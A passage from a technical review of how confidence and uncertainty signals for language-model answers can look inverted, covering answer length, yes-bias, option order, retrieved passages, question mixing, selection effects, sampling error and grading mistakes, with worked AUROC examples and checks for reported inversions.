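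Answer length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. In six of the models, no other signal's AUROC dropped as much.

### Signals that are mostly length

If wrong responses are longer, they will also contain more of almost anything one might count. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. After a regression removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

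The drop suggests that the count worked mainly because it measured length. It doesn't show that hedging indicates a right answer, since 0.474 is close to 0.5 and the result depends on how one controls for length. When Althoubi instead divided the hedge count by response length, the AUROC was 0.611.

Other studies disagree about whether hedging helps predict correctness once length is accounted for. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking because trace length and stated confidence are inconsistent across models. Pandey and colleagues tested this ratio on Apple's model and found that, with length removed, its AUROC was 0.449 on TriviaQA and 0.502 on GSM8K. Both intervals included 0.5, which is chance level. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that reasoning models hedged more densely on wrong answers in one of two tasks, even after controlling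 for length, while the difference in the other task was not significant.

The summed probability of a long response may also largely measure its length. In the tests by Devic and colleagues, summed probability had an average AUROC of 0.744 for OpenThinker2, compared with 0.728 for counting tokens.

### When length creates or hides an inversion

Correlations make it possible to separate the part of a signal that comes from length. Let $r_{sL}$ be the correlation of the signal with length, $r_{Lc}$ that of length with correctness, and $r_{sc \cdot L}$ the correlation of the signal with correctness after removing length from both. The signal's overall correlation with correctness is then

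$$r_{sc} = r_{sL}\,r_{Lc} + r_{sc \cdot L}\sqrt{(1 - r_{sL}^2)(1 - r_{Lc}^2)}$$

Suppose longer answers are more often wrong, with $r_{Lc} = -0.6$, and the signal is an average that rises with length, with $r_{sL} = 0.5$. The first term is then −0.30. If the signal also contains real information, with $r_{sc \cdot L} = 0.2$, the second term is +0.14, and the total correlation between the signal and correctness is −0.16. Length has inverted a signal that would help to compare answers of similar length.

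Now suppose the signal is a sum that falls with length, with $r_{sL} = -0.5$, and that among answers of similar length it tends to favour wrong ones, with $r_{sc \cdot L} = -0.2$. The first term is +0.30, the second is −0.14, and the total is +0.16. The signal looks useful over the whole test because length hides the inversion, which controlling for length would reveal.

Length is sometimes worth keeping. In Liu's GSM8K test, it predicted errors better than token entropy did, probably because it reflected difficulty. A monitor that selects questions for human review can use that information, and correcting for length would discard much of it. The add-back step of Vashurin and colleagues preserves it but requires graded answers from the same kind of task.

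The case for removing length is stronger when choosing among several answers to the same question, because differences in length can't come from differences in question difficulty. A longer answer may still be a sign that the attempt went wrong and the model kept trying, or it may only repeat more of the question.

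## Prompt wording, answer format and supplied context

Like answer length, the prompt can shift a confidence signal without any change in the model's knowledge. The prompt sets the possible answers, the order of the options, the wording of any request for a confidence rating, and the context supplied to the model.

### When "yes" is surer than "no"

Some models are more confident when they answer "yes" than when they answer "no". Suppose a model judges whether each of 100 photographs contains a dog, with a confidence of 0.9 for every "yes" and 0.7 for every "no". Here are two invented tests of that model.

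| Test | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few photographs contain a dog | 10 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 0.20 |
| Most photographs contain a dog | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.80 |

If $y_R$ is the share of right answers that are "yes" and $y_W$ is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(y_R - y_W)$$

In the test with few dogs, 10 of the 86 right answers and 10 of the 14 wrong ones are "yes", so confidence looks strongly inverted. With many dogs, the same higher confidence in "yes" answers appears to track correctness. The "yes" answers all have equal confidence, so the AUROC among them is 0.5 in both tests. This is probably why the models in *Answer or Defer?* had correlations of opposite sign on two sets of brain scans.

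Tests of vision models often look only for false positives, where the model reports an object that isn't there. Every such error is a "yes", so $y_W$, the share of "yes" among errors, is 1. If a signal reflects only the model's greater confidence when it answers "yes", its AUROC is $y/2$, where $y$ is the share of "yes" among all the other answers. It can't exceed 0.5 on such a test, whatever the mix of photographs.

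*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) found such an inversion in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images before answering. POPE questions are about whether an object appears in a photograph, and HallusionBench questions are about illusions, edited images and charts. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means errors tended to have higher answer entropy than correct answers, as expected of a useful uncertainty signal.

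| Comparison | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| False "yes" against all other answers | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| False "yes" against true "yes" | 0.492 | 0.662 |
| All wrong answers against all right ones | 0.554 | 0.602 |

On POPE, answer entropy was inverted as a signal of invented objects, but not of errors in general. Singal attributes the inversion to the model's greater confidence in "yes". The counts support this, since they imply that a false "yes" had lower entropy than a "no" in about 72% of pairs, and that entropy did not distinguish false "yes" answers from true ones. With only 34 false positives, the 0.392 estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

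Singal explains the HallusionBench result by arguing that harder questions produce real differences in entropy. The preference for "yes" also seems to have disappeared there, since a false "yes" had higher entropy than a "no" in about 77% of pairs. A correction fitted on POPE to offset more confident "yes" answers could therefore do harm on HallusionBench.

Singal also pooled the "yes" answers from both benchmarks and got an AUROC of 0.432, with a 95% interval of 0.386 to 0.478. The whole interval is below 0.5, but the inversion comes from combining two tests with different typical entropies. The pooled AUROC is lower than that of either benchmark alone. More than half of the pooled pairs compare a false "yes" from one benchmark with a true "yes" from the other, and those pairs must average about 0.28.

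On POPE, the reasoning model's answer entropy failed to separate false "yes" answers from true ones, and its preference for "yes" doesn't explain this. The version that answers without reasoning scored 0.899 on the same comparison, so the reasoning may have determined the answer before the model wrote it. Average entropy over the reasoning still scored 0.647. Answer entropy remained useful in two other models that can reason first, GLM-4.1V-9B and InternVL3-8B, at 0.716 and 0.675.

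### The order of the options

In multiple-choice tests, a model can favor a particular letter. Suppose it knows nothing about a question and picks C in nine samples out of ten. Agreement among the samples is 0.9, though C is no more likely to be right than any other letter. On a question where the model partly knows the answer, it might pick the right option in six samples out of ten, for an agreement of 0.6. If its guesses are usually wrong, this bias can make agreement higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

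Ding tested for such habits by shuffling the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions, 12 for each correct letter. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 answered every question 50 times in each of three orders, the original and two random ones. The accuracy of the most frequent answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions. Both models settled on D about 15% of the time before and after shuffling, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

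The avoidance of D is decent evidence of a preference for certain letters, but the drop in accuracy is harder to explain. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the random shuffle and should have stayed roughly even after it, so a fixed letter preference shouldn't change average accuracy much. Chance may account for part of the drop, because the 95% intervals for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41, overlap. A memorised order or a mistake in matching letters to the shuffled options could also contribute.

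Ding measured accuracy in this control, not how well agreement ranked the answers, so the control doesn't establish an inversion. It does suggest that agreement is better measured by rotating the options between samples and counting answers by content. A model that always picks C would then choose each of the four options equally often, and its agreement would fall from 1 to 0.25.

### How lucky guesses limit a signal

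Multiple choice also limits how well any confidence signal can do, because nothing in a model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Let $K$ be the share of questions it knows, $c$ the chance that a guess is right, and $a$ its accuracy. Then

$$a = K + (1-K)\,c, \qquad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

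At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one. Lucky guesses are no easier to tell from wrong guesses than a coin toss would make them, so they earn half a point per pair. Known answers make up $K/a$ of the right ones, which gives

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{K}{a}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{K}{2a}$$

On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the answers right with four options, so $K$ is 0.181 and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. This limits AUROC to at most 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is about 45% of the way from 0.5 to that limit, but only 21% of the way from 0.5 to 1.

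The ceiling rises with the number of answer options. For a model that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.67 on yes-or-no questions, 0.89 with four options and 0.96 with ten. When accuracy is barely above chance, almost no signal can work. The ceiling is only 0.56 for Llama-3-8B in Bahuguna's GPQA-Diamond test, where agreement was uninformative.

If a model does at least as well as chance, $K$ can't be negative, so the AUROC ceiling is at least 0.5. Lucky guesses can therefore make a good signal look weak, but they can't explain an AUROC clearly below 0.5.

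Althoubi checked 16 agreement scores, for eight models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and all were at least 0.094 below their ceilings. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would only lower the true limit, which seems right when it makes a guess better than chance. But some wrong options attract models, which then do worse than chance on those questions. To reach the same accuracy, the models must know more of the answers, so the true limit is higher than the formula gives. The ceiling is therefore best treated as a rough guide on tests with such options.

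### Changing the wording

Self-evaluation requires another prompt, and its wording can change the result. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared a plain question asking a model whether its chosen option was true or false with a version that presented the task as an audit. The options and the model's answers stayed the same. The table gives the AUROC of P(True) on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test.

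| Model | TruthfulQA, audit | TruthfulQA, plain | ARC-Challenge, audit | ARC-Challenge, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.524 | 0.494 | 0.489 | 0.463 |
| Phi-2 | 0.624 | 0.608 | 0.755 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.879 | 0.886 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The wording mattered most for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, where the plain question cut the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548. It hardly affected the larger Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is the only model whose AUROC crossed 0.5, but both values, 0.524 and 0.494, are so close to 0.5 that the crossing could be due to chance. That model was trained to reason before answering, but the test scored the answer options directly. It got only 27.8% of ARC-Challenge right, so the format probably didn't suit it.

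TinyLlama's P(True) was clearly inverted on TruthfulQA under both wordings, so the inversion doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. TinyLlama chose the right option only 26.5% of the time, but guessing can't explain the inversion, because P(True) was close to uninformative on ARC-Challenge, where the model did about as badly. A weak model may rate TruthfulQA's familiar falsehoods as truer than unfamiliar facts. The length-adjusted likelihood of the same TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.562, so only the self-evaluation was inverted.

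*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is a wider audit that varied both the question prompt and the rating scale. Its main results cover five instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, the models got 16% to 29% of answers right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal left both gaps positive for every model, and four of the five models shifted by less than 10 points. This is good evidence that the rating scale doesn't cause the overconfidence. However, the gaps measure calibration and don't show whether the models were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

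Some prompts produced hardly any usable ratings. With one paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable rating for only 0.2% of the sentences in a sentiment test and 0.6% of those in a news-sorting test. With other prompts, between 29% and 100% of its answers had readable ratings, depending on the task. When few ratings are readable, an AUROC calculated from them alone would describe a small and possibly unusual group of answers.

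Moving the instruction away from the sentence the model had to classify lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points across five models and two tests. A test that mixes prompt layouts would therefore also mix different error rates. If the less accurate layout also raises confidence, the signal could look inverted for the same reason as with the surer "yes".

The answer format can also cause grading errors. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, their scoring rule looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line. The models usually put it elsewhere, so measured accuracy averaged 14.2%, compared with 75.5% after a better search of the same responses. If the better search was right, only about 29% of the answers marked wrong were wrong. If the rule also missed correct answers at random, then by the formula from Santilli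 and colleagues, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.59. If it missed the model's more confident answers more often, the measured AUROC could fall below 0.5.

### Misleading passages

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. If a passage contains an answer, the model can copy it. The probability the model assigns to that answer then depends on how clearly the passage states it, so a false answer can get as high a probability as a true one.

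Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested this with 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the false passage.

On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one, the false passage made all three models more certain, although we might expect a conflict with a model's own knowledge to make it less certain. The effect was strongest for Gemma3-12B and modest for Fanar1-9B. Correct passages also reduced uncertainty on questions that the models had previously got wrong. A passage therefore seems to make a model more certain whether or not the passage is true.

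Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty from raw token scores, before the conversion to probabilities, and used only the most certain tokens of each response. Raw scores can exaggerate how much context changes a model's certainty. In their opening example, where Qwen2.5-7B names the US president, the top token's score rises from 30.6 without context to 45.3 with a false statement about the election. Judging by the scores they list for competing tokens, its probability was already about 0.98 without context, so it could rise by at most about 0.02.

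They report no AUROC for the answers with false passages, but the likely effect depends on how many questions come with a passage and how many of those passages are false. If every question has a passage and some passages are false, both right and wrong answers are copied from passages, and confidence should be nearly uninformative. If only some questions have a passage, and those passages are often false, wrong answers copied from them will tend to have higher confidence than right answers from memory. Confidence would then anti-correlate with correctness, even though the signals were useful for the same models without passages. On three ordinary test sets, mean log-probability had AUROCs of 0.545 to 0.806, and P(True) had AUROCs of 0.530 to 0.779.

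### Part of the evidence

Giving a model only some of the correct facts it needs might also raise its confidence in a wrong answer. Lathkar (2026) tested this in *Anchored Confabulation* on 160 MuSiQue questions that each need three linked facts. For example, to name the country where a film's director was born, a model needs the director, the birthplace and the country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from retrieved passages, and Lathkar added zero to three of the correct intermediate facts to the prompt.

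Lathkar's scale is reversed, so a figure above 0.5 means an inverted signal. The next table also gives the equivalent AUROC on the usual scale.

| Facts added | Lathkar's figure | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.464 |

Lathkar concludes that one confirmed fact commits the model to filling in the others fluently from memory. This would fit the way a chain of reasoning can commit a model to its answer. But the rise of 0.043 from adding one fact could be chance, even though using the same questions throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.045, and Lathkar tests whether each one differs significantly from 0.5, not from the others.

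The experiment also doesn't directly measure whether answers were wrong. Lathkar labeled a question a failure if a second system, which retrieves facts from a graph of linked entities, answered it better than the ordinary system did. If both systems did equally badly, the question did not count as a failure. Such cases may be common, because the ordinary system's answers to MuSiQue questions had an average word-overlap score of only 0.083. Lathkar kept the same labels after adding facts to the prompt, so an answer that the extra facts had corrected would still count as a failure.

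The confidence measure is also a problem because it counts an answer as confident if it contains few hedging phrases and many names, so it partly measures style. Lathkar reports a higher figure, 0.702, for three-step MuSiQue questions with no facts added, probably from a fuller measure of confidence. The difference between 0.613 and 0.702 is about twice the rise from adding one fact. After one added fact, GPT-4o's stated rating scored 0.684, while the count of hedges and names scored 0.564. This supports Lathkar's account and suggests that the inversion may extend beyond hedging style, at least on these marks.

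Many of the other tests found no such effect:

- Without retrieved passages, adding one fact gave 0.534, which was not significantly different from 0.5.
- On two-step questions from HotpotQA that link one entity to another, the figure was 0.444 with no facts and 0.405 with one, so confidence was not inverted.
- On two-step MuSiQue questions, one fact changed the figure only from 0.682 to 0.676.
- Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.616 on the three-step questions and showed no rise after one fact.

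Lathkar proposes that the rise appears once a model has about a third of the facts, and cites a "weaker spike" on four-step questions as support. But the figure for those questions fell from 0.672 to 0.649 after one fact. Lathkar also reports that a prompt telling the model to express uncertainty about the missing facts reduced the figure from 0.656 to 0.538. But 0.656 is for Claude Sonnet and 0.538 is for GPT-4o, whose figure without the prompt was 0.564, so the like-for-like fall is only 0.026.

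The results suggest that confident wording can be a sign of a wrong answer on some multi-step questions. They give much weaker support to the claim that adding one true fact strengthens this link.

### Missing definitions

A prompt can omit a necessary fact without any sign that it is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause may answer that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. This wrong answer looks complete under the ordinary meaning of the word, so little in the prompt would make the model uncertain.

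A controlled test used made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions. It got 44.2% wrong when the vocabulary redefined a common word, 25.3% when the word was invented, and 14.8% when the word kept its usual meaning. The invented words were the rarest, so rarity wasn't the main difficulty.

Over all 456 questions in the comparison, AUROC was 0.616 for both agreement and entropy over ten samples, and 0.617 for stated confidence. For redefined common words, it fell to 0.557 for the two sampling signals and 0.463 for stated confidence. Wu and Xiao give no interval for the 0.463. The interval for stated confidence over all 456 questions extends about 0.06 either side, and a subset has a wider one, so 0.463 is better read as uninformative than as inverted.

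In a larger set of 761 questions, all ten samples repeated the original error in 93 of 229 cases (41%). A model that knew nothing of the local meanings might have been expected to do this almost every time. The rate is also well below the 70% or more that would have inverted semantic entropy in the tests by Tan and colleagues, which fits the weak but positive results here.

Supplying the definition improved both accuracy and how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers. DeepSeek's accuracy on the 761 questions rose from 69.9% to 96.6% with the source's own definition, but only to 70.8% with an explanation the model wrote from prior knowledge. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer. With short definitions drafted from the source, the score's AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the invented vocabularies and from 0.636 to 0.868 on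 real contracts. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so part of the improvement in AUROC may come from removing the errors that were hardest to detect.

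## Inversions produced by the choice of test questions

The choice of questions can change which errors a test contains, as can adding a definition to the prompt. AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, including answers to different kinds of questions. A signal can therefore rank answers perfectly within each kind of question and still be inverted over the whole test.

### Mixing two kinds of question

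Suppose a model answers 100 trick questions, getting most of them wrong with high confidence, and 100 questions about obscure facts, getting most of them right with low confidence.

| Type | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC within the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 0.95 | 90 at 0.90 | 1.0 |
| B | 90 at 0.60 | 10 at 0.50 | 1.0 |

The 100 right and 100 wrong answers make 10,000 pairs. The 10 right type A answers rank above all 100 wrong answers, which gives 1,000 correctly ordered pairs. The 90 right type B answers rank above the 10 type B errors, which adds 900 more, but they rank below the 90 type A errors in the remaining 8,100 pairs. The pooled AUROC is 1,900 / 10,000, or 0.19.

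Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, start from a general version of this count. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of all right answers that come from type $g$, $\omega_h$ the share of all wrong answers that come from type $h$, and $A_{gh}$ the chance that a right answer from $g$ outranks a wrong one from $h$. Then

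$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} \rho_g\,\omega_h\,A_{gh}$$

In the example, every $A_{gh}$ is 1 except for right answers of type B against wrong answers of type A, where it is 0. The pooled AUROC is therefore 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19. Changing the mix of question types changes only the shares. If type A made up 10% of the questions instead of half, the AUROC would be 0.51, and at 5% it would be 0.68.

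The inversion is real for a monitor that applies one threshold to the whole even mixture. If it accepts the more confident half of the answers, it accepts all 100 answers of type A, 90 of which are wrong. Within each type of question, however, the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

One remedy is to replace each confidence with its percentile among answers of the same type, giving tied answers the midpoint of their range. The wrong answers of type A then score 0.45 and the right answers of type B score 0.55, so the pooled AUROC becomes 1. This method requires each question's type but no graded answers. However, it discards any information in the signal about which type is easier.

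Movahhedrad and colleagues tried a similar remedy on 11,019 published answers from Stable LM 2 12B, comparing 35 uncertainty methods across four tasks. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. For 66 of these pairs, some mixture of the tasks reversed the order. Converting the scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals. The researchers searched for mixtures that would cause a reversal, so the 66 cases don't show how often one would happen in practice. These reversals also concern which of two methods is better, not whether either is inverted, but the cause is the same.

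Pooling results across question types can also hide an inversion. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite questions about sounds, images and combinations of the two, sampling six answers per question. Agreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.451 on the audio questions and 0.723 on the visual ones. The pooled AUROC was 0.599, which is above chance and so doesn't reveal the inversion on audio. When MiniCPM answered the same audio questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.724, so audio questions alone don't cause the inversion.

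In other cases, pooling tasks makes a signal look better than it is. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.820 for a model whose AUROC on individual tasks ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The pooled figure was high partly because the model's confidence reflected which dataset a question came from.

The same thing happens when a test pools several answers to each question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and the signal gives all ten a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and the signal gives all ten a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5. In their tests of five reasoning models, token certainty was better at identifying questions a model usually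 gets right than at picking out the right answers to a single question. A high pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a signal can be used to choose among answers to the same question.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

A choice of test questions can invert an uncertainty signal only if it favours confident errors over hesitant ones, or hesitant right answers over confident ones. Making the test harder isn't enough by itself, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong. Discarding nine tenths of the right answers at random, for example, leaves it unchanged on average.

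Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 with more confidence than it has in any right answer and 80 with less confidence than it has in any right answer. The AUROC is 0.80. If a test includes all 20 confident errors but only five of the others, the AUROC falls to 5/25, or 0.20.

People who choose test questions could cause an inversion without ever measuring confidence. If they keep only the questions that a model fails five times in a row, they will keep every question the model always gets wrong, but only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of those it gets wrong 60% of the time. Errors that the model repeats in every sample have high agreement, and this filter always keeps them. Tan and colleagues selected unanimous errors directly, which is the extreme case.

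This kind of filter affects some models more than others. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3 to filter part of TruthfulQA, and *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that later GPT-3 models, such as Davinci-002, did significantly better on the unfiltered part.

Selection can also make a general ability look much worse than it is. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in 30 languages, selected items that at least two of five models had gotten wrong. Several models scored near chance on these items, but scored 0.68 to 0.94 on 541 items chosen without this selection (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

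Selecting test questions that models fail may change the models' scores more than their ranking. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected questions about Taiwan based on which ones a pool of models failed. A model from outside the pool scored 72.0% on the full 2,665 questions and 59.0% on the 1,696 selected ones. But when the researchers left each model in turn out of the selection, the ranking of the models stayed the same. The study measured how well models did the task, so we don't yet know whether rankings of confidence signals are as stable.

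A clear inversion on a selected test shows that the signal can mislead on questions of that kind. This matters if a monitor's users often ask such questions or if attackers look for them. But we can't infer from the inversion how common those questions are in ordinary use, or what the signal's AUROC would be there.

The most direct check is to grade the model's answers to a random sample of ordinary questions. If the test's builders recorded how often they kept each kind of question, they can also correct for the selection. In the example with 100 errors, they kept one in 16 of the hesitant errors, so counting each one kept 16 times restores the AUROC of 0.80. *Benchmark Inflation* notes that the GPT-3 model Lin and colleagues used to filter TruthfulQA is no longer available, so nobody can now repeat that filtering on new questions.

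### How far chance can move an AUROC

An AUROC below 0.5 can also be luck, even on a random sample. The usual formula for its standard error comes from a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil, which Del and colleagues cite for the definition of AUROC as a comparison of pairs. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_R$ for the number of right answers and $n_W$ for the number of wrong ones,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}}$$

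$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random right answers both rank above the same wrong one, and $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one right answer ranks above two random wrong ones. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share an answer are not independent. For example, 50 right and 50 wrong answers make 2,500 pairs from only 100 answers.

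Here is what the formula gives for an observed AUROC of 0.40.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.057 | 0.29–0.51 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.043 | 0.32–0.48 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.34–0.46 |

With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a value of 0.40 is compatible with an uninformative signal. Adding 900 right answers would improve precision less than having 200 of each, because the smaller group limits precision. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a rough and more cautious rule, $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller group. For 50 errors, this gives 0.071.

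Uncertainty signals are hard to test on accurate models because these models make few errors. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek gave 90 right answers and nine wrong ones. With those counts, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard error of about 0.10.

The formula also assumes independent answers. Eight samples from one problem aren't independent, so Althoubi computed intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole problems, keeping each problem's samples together.

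Searching many categories or models makes finding a low AUROC much more likely. Suppose a researcher tests an uninformative signal in 20 separate categories, each with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. About half the AUROCs will be below 0.5, and the lowest will be about 0.39 on average. There is a 40% chance that at least one will be significantly below 0.5 at the usual 5% level. Even a mildly useful signal, with a true AUROC of 0.55, will score below 0.5 in about one category in five.

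The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories of this size, an AUROC would have to be below about 0.33 to count as inverted, or below about 0.41 if each category had 200 answers of each kind. The correction has to cover every test in the search. According to Althoubi, an earlier version of that study corrected for each model separately, which made the correction about six times too weak.

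Another safeguard is to test the same claim on new data. Movahhedrad and colleagues found 62 reversals in one half of their data, among pairs of methods where one had won on every task. When they applied the same mixtures to the other half, 55 of the reversals persisted.

### Coding and marking errors

Some inversions are mistakes in the analysis. If a program treats high entropy as high confidence, the ranking of every untied pair reverses and an AUROC of 0.72 becomes 0.28. Althoubi guarded against this by defining the direction of every signal in one table and testing the code. Readers can also get the direction wrong, because some papers report AUROC for detecting wrong answers and others for detecting right ones. For example, an AUROC above 0.5 in Lathkar's results indicates an inversion.

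Missing values are a less obvious cause of inversion. Suppose a signal has an AUROC of 0.75 on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but the software can't read the confidence of 40 of the right ones and records it as 0. Those 40 rank below every wrong answer, assuming all the wrong ones have a confidence above 0. If the other 60 are typical, the AUROC drops to 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45.

Unreadable answers can also distort measured agreement. One of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test until Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of the options.

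Marking errors can change a study's main conclusion, as Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found after publishing. The study, first released in March 2026, used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people tell two situations apart. It tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. The confidence signal was the mean log-probability of the answer. Cacioli measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness the signal removed:

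$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the entropy of whether an answer is right, and $I$ is the average reduction in that entropy once the confidence is known. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right, and would be 1 if confidence fully determined it.

An earlier version reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking ($\rho = -1.00$). That ranking compares models, so it does not show that the signal was inverted within any one model. On TriviaQA, the signal's AUROC was at least 0.747 for every model both before and after the correction.

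Cacioli's scoring program accepted an answer if it matched a listed answer exactly or closely, but often rejected a full sentence that contained the right name. Among 1,200 answers that people also marked, the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response containing a listed answer, which raised its agreement with human markers from 0.76 to 0.86.

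On TriviaQA, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models' to the third most informative. The correlation weakened to −0.80, and was 0.00 on a second question set, Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

The correction also lowered the AUROC of Mistral's confidence from 0.855 to 0.792. The right answers that the old program rejected must therefore have generally had lower confidence than those it accepted, so marking them wrong had made the signal look better. The new program still makes errors, since 18.4% of the answers it rejects are right, and this rate varies by a factor of 2.4 between models.

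The definition of a right answer can matter as much as mistakes in applying it. Of the 62 reversals that Movahhedrad and colleagues found, only 13 persisted in the second half of the data under all three definitions they tried.

### Checks for a reported inversion

Anyone reporting an inversion should be able to show the following:

- **Direction:** the raw confidence values are higher for wrong answers, with missing values counted separately.
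- **Marking:** people have re-marked a random sample of answers, including some that the grader rejected, and the inversion persists.
- **Chance:** the whole interval is below 0.5 after allowing for repeated samples and for every category or model searched.
- **Replication:** the signal is inverted on new questions of the same kind.
- **Mixture:** the AUROC within each type of question appears next to the pooled figure.
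- **Selection:** the report explains how its authors chose the questions and compares them with those the model will receive in use.

Mason and Anand report an inversion of stated confidence but give no average ratings that would confirm its direction. Their first grader was only 68.8% accurate, so they replaced it with another, which agreed with human grading by one of the two authors on 75 of 80 answers. They also give no confidence interval for the AUROCs. If each model answered their 200 test questions and got about 48 wrong, the standard error would be roughly 0.05. Even their highest AUROC, 0.36, would then be nearly three standard errors below 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

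The mixture of questions is a more serious concern, because Mason and Anand report no AUROC within any single type of question. The models could have ranked their answers sensibly within each type, as in the example with types A and B. The inversion probably holds for a monitor that receives a similar mixture, but it needs to be tested within each type before anyone applies it to the models' judgement in general.

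The half of the TruthfulQA categories where Liu found an inverted signal does worse on these checks. The direction is probably coded correctly, because token entropy worked as expected on mathematics in the same study. But the interval includes 0.5 even before correcting for the search across 24 categories. The marking is also uncertain, since the word-overlap grader left 36.5% of answers ambiguous. The direction in each category also did not carry over reliably to other models. These results justify retesting particular subjects with more questions, but not reversing the signal in any of them.

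## Monitors that rely on an inverted signal

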